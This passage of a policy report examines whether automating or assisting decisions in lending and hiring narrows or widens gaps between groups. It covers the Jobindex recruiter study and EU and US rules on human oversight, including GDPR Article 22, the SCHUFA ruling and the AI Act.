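Giacoletti, Heimer and Yu (2026), in *Temporal Focal Points and Economic Outcomes*, give a reason to think that hidden financial differences don't fully explain the gap in approvals. They studied applications from 2018 to 2022 and accounted for applicants' finances and the automated recommendations. The approval rate was 2.4 percentage points lower for Black applicants than for similar white applicants in the first week of the month, but there was no gap in the last week.

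Loan officers help applicants complete the process and often have monthly targets. One sample contract required three loans or $600,000 in lending per month. Applicants, by contrast, don't become safer borrowers as the month goes on. The gap narrowed by 25% to 35% more when the loan officer had lent less than most colleagues in the previous month.

These targets may affect the gap by prompting loan officers to give borrowers extra help. In a national survey, Black borrowers were more likely to report that they had to refile paperwork, correct errors in their credit records or wait for a revised property assessment. A loan officer who still needs another loan to meet a target has more reason to sort out such problems. Bhutta and colleagues also found evidence that lenders gave minority borrowers poorer service.

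Borrowers' preferences could also explain the timing, because the records give the date a loan closed, not the date the lender approved it, and borrowers can save on interest by closing at the end of the month. Giacoletti and colleagues found that Black borrowers did not respond more strongly to this saving than others did. They estimate that borrowers' preferences explain less than half of the change.

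If unequal help causes part of the gap, making the automated recommendation binding would not close the gap completely, because applicants would still need someone to help them submit complete and accurate information. Howell and colleagues raise a similar concern, that small firms might lose personal help when a lender automates. In the pandemic programme, however, the benefits of automation seem to have outweighed any such loss.

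### Recruiters and a model's list of candidates

At Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, recruiters search more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, they have first seen a list of 100 candidates from a model that compares the text of the job advertisement with each CV. Recruiters can study the list or go straight to their own searches. The search results hide candidates' names, photographs, dates of birth and gender.

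In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 jobs that recruiters completed between April 2023 and July 2025. Recruiters checked the model's list for 37,070 of them and skipped it for the other 21,695. Where candidates had not stated their gender, the researchers inferred it from first names, using a method that was correct about 99% of the time when it returned a result.

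Their measure is the share of women with a CV online whom recruiters contacted, divided by the same share for men. A ratio of 1 means equal rates. If the database held equal numbers of women and men, a ratio of 0.8 would mean that recruiters contacted eight women for every ten men.

| Who chose the candidates | Ratio of women's rate to men's |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.813 |
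| Recruiters who checked the list, all contacts | 0.854 |
| Their contacts from the list | 0.791 |
| Their contacts from later searches | 0.876 |

The model's figure comes from simulating automation. If recruiters contacted 20 people about a job, Kaya and Bogers took the model's top 20 candidates for that job. Because the model and the recruiters selected the same number of people, a difference in overall selection rates can't explain the difference in the ratios.

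Recruiters who checked the list had the most equal results, and Kaya and Bogers conclude that the combination of people and AI is "more than the sum of its parts". The evidence for this is weak. The advantage over recruiters who skipped the list is only 0.041 in the published averages, though it is 0.063 in the article's text. More importantly, recruiters chose when to check the list, often based on how difficult a job seemed and its industry. They may have checked it more often for jobs that suited more of the women in the database.

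The model's selections suggest that the jobs did differ. Their ratio was 0.710 for jobs where recruiters checked the list and 0.699 for all jobs, which implies roughly 0.68 for jobs where recruiters skipped it. The same model was used for both groups, so the difference of about 0.03 must come from the jobs and the available candidates. That difference is nearly as large as the 0.041 advantage that Kaya and Bogers attribute to using the list.

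The difference between recruiters and the model is more convincing because it appears in both sets of jobs. The ratio was about 0.14 higher for recruiters' contacts than for the model's choices in jobs where recruiters checked the list, and about 0.13 higher in jobs where they skipped it. The records therefore suggest that automating the contacts would have widened the gap between women and men, but they provide little evidence that showing recruiters the list narrowed it.

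It isn't clear how recruiters did this without seeing candidates' gender. When they skipped the list, the ratio was 0.687 among candidates who appeared on their screens, 0.693 among those whose CVs they opened and 0.813 among those they contacted. Kaya and Bogers suggest that closer attention leads to fairer choices, and that recruiters may consciously or unconsciously seek variety. Alternatively, the women in the search results may have been better matches on average, and recruiters may have noticed this when they read more closely.

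If attention matters, a better model could weaken this correction. Kaya and Bogers cite experiments by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when they received high-quality AI advice, apparently because they stopped paying attention. They also cite a study by Peng and colleagues in which people assessed lists that already had equal numbers of women and men. The equal numbers reduced gender bias in some professions, but not where people had strong preferences.

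The more equal choices at Jobindex did not obviously lower the quality of matches. Jobs with a higher ratio had a very slightly higher share of candidates who responded positively. But most candidates didn't respond, and Jobindex doesn't know whom employers eventually hired.

Other evidence suggests that overriding a hiring model can lower the quality of hires. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers who more often hired against the test's recommendations ended up with worse hires on average, judged by how long the workers stayed. That result doesn't show whether the managers' choices widened or narrowed gaps between groups.

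### Why the results point in different directions

Automation replaced a different kind of human decision in each case. Bank staff had far more loan applications than they could process, could see owners' names, and had little official guidance on whom to serve first. Jobindex's recruiters could not see candidates' names or photographs, which left less scope for prejudice that automation could remove. Recruiters' prejudice might be greater on sites that show more about candidates. Kaya and Bogers cite research on a recruitment platform where people from immigrant and minority backgrounds received 4% to 19% fewer contact messages than other citizens.

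The loan software mainly applied the programme's rules, so it did not need to learn from the banks' past choices. Jobindex's model learned from how people had responded when recruiters contacted them. Kaya and Bogers think it may have picked up bias from the years when recruiters could see names and photographs. Hiding those details from recruiters would not remove any such bias from the model.

Mortgage underwriting systems learn from borrowers' defaults under rules that forbid the use of race, whereas general-purpose language models are trained without that restriction. Public Citizen's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending* describes a test by Bowen and colleagues, who varied the race on real loan applications. They found that the language models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical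 applicants, but that these disparities could be eliminated. Replacing an underwriting system with a language model could therefore change the racial gap in lending even if the lender's staff behaved as before.

Automation also let banks process more loans, so lending to one firm did not necessarily mean refusing another. Jobindex, by contrast, tells its recruiters to contact about 15 to 25 people per job, so a model that recommends more men leaves fewer places for women.

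Finally, the studies measure different gaps. The Lendio comparison covers similar firms that applied for the same kind of loan. The Jobindex ratio compares all women and men with CVs online, whatever their occupation. Suppose 800 of 1,000 women and 200 of 1,000 men are nurses, and everyone else is an engineer. If recruiters have more engineering jobs to fill and contact 10% of engineers and 5% of nurses, regardless of gender, they will contact 60 women and 90 men. That gives a ratio of 0.67, even though women and men in the same occupation have the same chance of being contacted.

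Occupation doesn't explain the whole gap at Jobindex, because men had the higher contact rate in about 85% of its 87 job categories. Occupation also matters less when comparing recruiters with the model, because both chose candidates for the same vacancies. But neither the ratio nor the breakdown by category accounts for candidates' qualifications, so the records can't show how much of the gap was unwarranted or whether recruiters reduced the unwarranted part.

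## Laws that require a human decision-maker

The law can prevent an organisation from choosing between automation and assistance solely by which leaves the smaller gap between groups. European law directly restricts some automated decisions. Several American rules require notices, appeals or audits for automation, which gives organisations a reason to have a person make the decision using the model's output. Most of these rules apply according to how much that person is involved, regardless of the effect on different groups.

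### Europe's limit on automated decisions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

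Human intervention on request can create a disparity between groups that ask for it at different rates, even if the system and the reviewers treat them alike. Suppose a lender's system wrongly refuses 100 people in each of two groups, and 40 in the first group and 20 in the second ask for a review. If reviewers correct half of the mistakes they see, the first group is left with 80 wrongful refusals and the second with 90.

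In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the EU's Court of Justice considered how much human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score but, citing trade secrecy, would not disclose what went into it or how much each item counted. It also argued that its clients, the lenders, made the actual decisions.

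The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a bank almost always refused an applicant whose score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring, and the bank generally couldn't, because it didn't have the information. Under the ruling, a credit agency must explain how it produces such a score, and it needs one of the three exceptions to produce one at all.

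An arrangement that looks like assistance can therefore count as automation in law. The boundary is unclear because the ruling doesn't specify the percentage of cases in which a lender must follow the score for this to apply. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, notes that the court relied on the German court's description of what lenders do. A lender that wants to show it does not draw strongly on scores has a reason to let staff override them more often, whether or not the overrides are right.

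The court listed discrimination among the risks that Article 22 guards against. That concern is reasonable for a model like the Danish job portal's, but in the American pandemic loan programme it was the manual lenders who treated Black-owned firms worse than similar firms.

Article 22 may change. The European Commission proposed moving away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to the digital rights group EDRi (2026). An early compromise among member states seems to have dropped that change (EDRi, *Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). The member states settled their position in October 2026, and White reported that negotiations on the final text would follow (*EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The existing article applies in the meantime.

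### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates assistance as well as automation. Its strictest requirements cover "high-risk" systems, which include some used in education, public administration, hiring, credit scoring and medicine, as *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists them. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people responsible must be able to:

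- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system

These requirements govern the design of the system and don't generally oblige a person to decide each case. An employer could let a model reject applicants while a supervisor monitored the results and could intervene, although the employer would still have to comply with Article 22 of the GDPR. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, unless the law waives this for policing, migration, border control or asylum.

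Article 14 of the EU AI Act names one way oversight can fail, excessive deference to the system. But judges in Kentucky widened the racial gap by departing from a recommendation more often for Black defendants, and a warning about automation bias would not have discouraged that. The Joint Research Centre's experiment with professionals suggested that awareness may not reduce deference much either.

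Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already in use by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly, so a private employer could keep an older hiring tool without meeting the requirement. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

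### American rules that depend on human involvement

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22. The best-known limit in criminal sentencing comes from *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores but not to treat them as the deciding factor.

From January 2027, California's privacy regulations will require businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions about lending, housing, education, jobs or health care to notify people and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. The rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business avoids them if a person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

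This test requires more than having someone click "approve", but it covers only what reviewers know, do and are allowed to do. A business doesn't have to show that their reviews correct mistakes, or that they correct as many for one group as for another. It can therefore avoid having to provide notices and opt-outs by adding a reviewer who meets the test, even if that reviewer widens the disparity between groups.

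California's civil rights regulations on employment, in force since October 2025, remove that incentive by covering any computer system that makes an employment decision or helps a person make one. The employer remains answerable for discrimination either way.

Colorado's 2024 AI act similarly covered systems that make an important decision or are a "substantial factor" in one. It required organisations using these systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and it let people appeal adverse decisions, with human review where technically feasible. Legislators postponed the act from February to June 2026 and continued to debate narrowing or replacing it, so the 2024 text shows one way to draft such a law but is not a guide to current duties.

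A threshold based on human involvement is also hard to enforce. New York City requires a yearly bias audit of hiring tools that replace or "substantially assist" discretionary decisions, but employers judge for themselves whether a tool meets that description. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) examined 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Outsiders can't tell how many of the rest were breaking the law and how many had decided that their recruiters relied on the tool too little for the requirement to apply.

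### The legal risk of group-aware predictions

In Gillis and colleagues' model, a prediction that takes group membership into account can narrow the disparity caused by a biased decision-maker, while a prediction that ignores group membership leaves it unchanged. Under discrimination law, however, the prediction that uses group membership is legally riskier.

American law distinguishes between treating people differently because of a protected characteristic (disparate treatment) and using a neutral practice that affects groups unequally (disparate impact). An employer can defend a neutral practice by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business. A prediction that uses race or sex as an input is much harder to defend, because it explicitly treats individuals differently. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 also forbids employers to adjust test scores, or use different cut-offs,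 by race or sex, and federal credit rules generally bar lenders from considering race or sex.

Treating people differently because of an accurate generalisation about their group can still be unlawful. In *City of Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978), an employer required women to pay about 15% more than men into a pension fund because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court accepted that the generalisation was true but ruled against the employer, because the law protects individuals and many women do not outlive the average man.

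The same reasoning could apply to a group-aware prediction that narrows the gap between two groups by lowering an evaluator's estimates for the overrated one. If a member of that group lost a job as a result, the narrower gap would be little comfort to them.

The rules vary. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin court accepted a score that took gender into account because this made it more accurate. In April 2025 the president ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, although job applicants can still bring such cases themselves. This has somewhat reduced the legal risk to American organisations of using a group-blind tool with unequal results, but not the risk of using a group-aware tool.

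EU law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination, and direct discrimination is harder to justify. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice ended an exemption that had let insurers charge women and men different prices based on accurate statistics. The GDPR separately bars automated decisions from relying on ethnicity, religion, health and other sensitive data without explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Either way, suitable safeguards are required. Sex and age are not on that list, so equality law is the main obstacle to using them.

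Under the 2026 amendments to the AI Act, organisations may still use sensitive data to look for bias where this is strictly necessary and other data would not be enough. The amendments extend this permission beyond the developers of high-risk systems to the organisations that use them. This matters for assisted decisions because bias can also come from the user's actions, a point included in the amendments. A hospital could in principle check whether a model helps its doctors less when they treat patients from one ethnic group.

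The permission is optional and narrow. An organisation must delete the data once it has corrected the bias, so the permission is poorly suited to a tool that needs each person's ethnicity for every prediction. The organisation could instead use the data to show reviewers how their past overrides had affected each group. That might correct some of the same mistaken beliefs without using anyone's ethnicity in an individual prediction, though it differs from the intervention in Gillis and colleagues' model.

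### Whether people can do what the rules expect

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people are often unable to provide the oversight required of them, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt tools they should have rejected. Green calls it "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively (quoted in Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026, *Humanwashing*).

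Wilson and colleagues support this with a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone, and the losses were in decision tasks. Combining them reduced accuracy when the AI was better than the person and improved it otherwise. An oversight rule could therefore reduce accuracy more as models improve. But the comparison is demanding, since an assisted person can do worse than the model and still do much better than an unaided person. It also doesn't measure gaps between groups.

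The evidence on disparities between groups only partly supports Green's objection. Doctors corrected little of the bias in the cost-based health score, but Allegheny County's hotline workers, who had heard the allegation, left a smaller racial gap than their tool would have alone. Green's objection is strongest when the required reviewer has no information beyond the model's inputs.

Green proposes moving the burden of proof to the agency, without concluding that governments should automate. The agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works, then submit both to public review. To apply this to disparities, the agency would test the assisted decisions for each group before adopting the tool. The test would take time and money, and might not give a clear answer for small groups.

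### Who gets a human decision

Rules about human involvement also have to deal with partial automation, in which a person decides only some of the cases. In *Is That Your Final Decision?*, Binns and Veale (2021) point out that a system can have adequate human input in general and still decide some people's cases automatically. The step that sorts people into automated or human decisions is also automated, and it can treat groups differently before any reviewer sees a case.

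Suppose everyone who applies for a loan would repay it. A model instantly approves 80 of 100 applicants in group A and 50 of 100 in group B, and sends the rest to staff, who wrongly refuse one in five in each group. Group A has 4 wrongful refusals and group B has 10. The gap comes entirely from the model sending more of group B to staff. But a person made every refusal, and staff treated both groups alike, so a check of staff decisions alone would not reveal the disparity.

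It isn't obvious how Article 22 applies here. Binns and Veale ask whether a decision is "significant" because of what it could do to anyone or only because of what it did to a particular person. On the second reading, Article 22 might not cover the sorting, because the only outcome the model delivers by itself is an approval. The SCHUFA ruling suggests that it might, since the court looked past the final step to an earlier one that largely determined the result. But the score in that case nearly always led to refusal, whereas here most of the people the model refers for human review still get a loan.

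### Responsibility and the right to object

Some people would keep human decision-makers even if they made no fewer mistakes than a model. A person can listen to an objection that the model has no input for, give reasons, and answer for the result. On this view, someone who loses a job or goes to jail is owed a decision by a person who could have decided otherwise. A model's lower error rate would not make up for the lack of such a decision, just as an accurate verdict would not make up for the lack of a trial.

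The argument is serious, but it supports a right to challenge decisions more clearly than it supports requiring a person to make every one. An automated refusal with a prompt, well-staffed appeal process could be easier to contest than a loan officer's unexplained judgement. But appeals help only those who know about them and have the time to use them.

Holding reviewers responsible can also discourage them from correcting the tool, because of the fear of blame that McLaughlin and Spiess describe. If a law makes reviewers answerable but following the tool's recommendation remains the safe choice, the law may produce the deference that Article 14 warns about.

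Wilson and colleagues also object that a nominal reviewer can hide who really decides, which they call "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. The law can reward this practice, because Article 22 and the right to an explanation of an automated decision's logic apply only if the decision is solely automated. An organisation that adds a reviewer may therefore have to give the people affected less information. They also criticise a proposed EU directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, because it excluded systems with a human role and so encouraged companies to claim one.

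When a reviewer signs decisions that a model effectively makes, the source of a gap between groups is harder to trace. The organisation can attribute the gap to the reviewer's judgement, and the reviewer can attribute it to the model. Distinguishing the model's effect from the reviewer's requires a record of the model's output, the reviewer's decision and the reason for any override.
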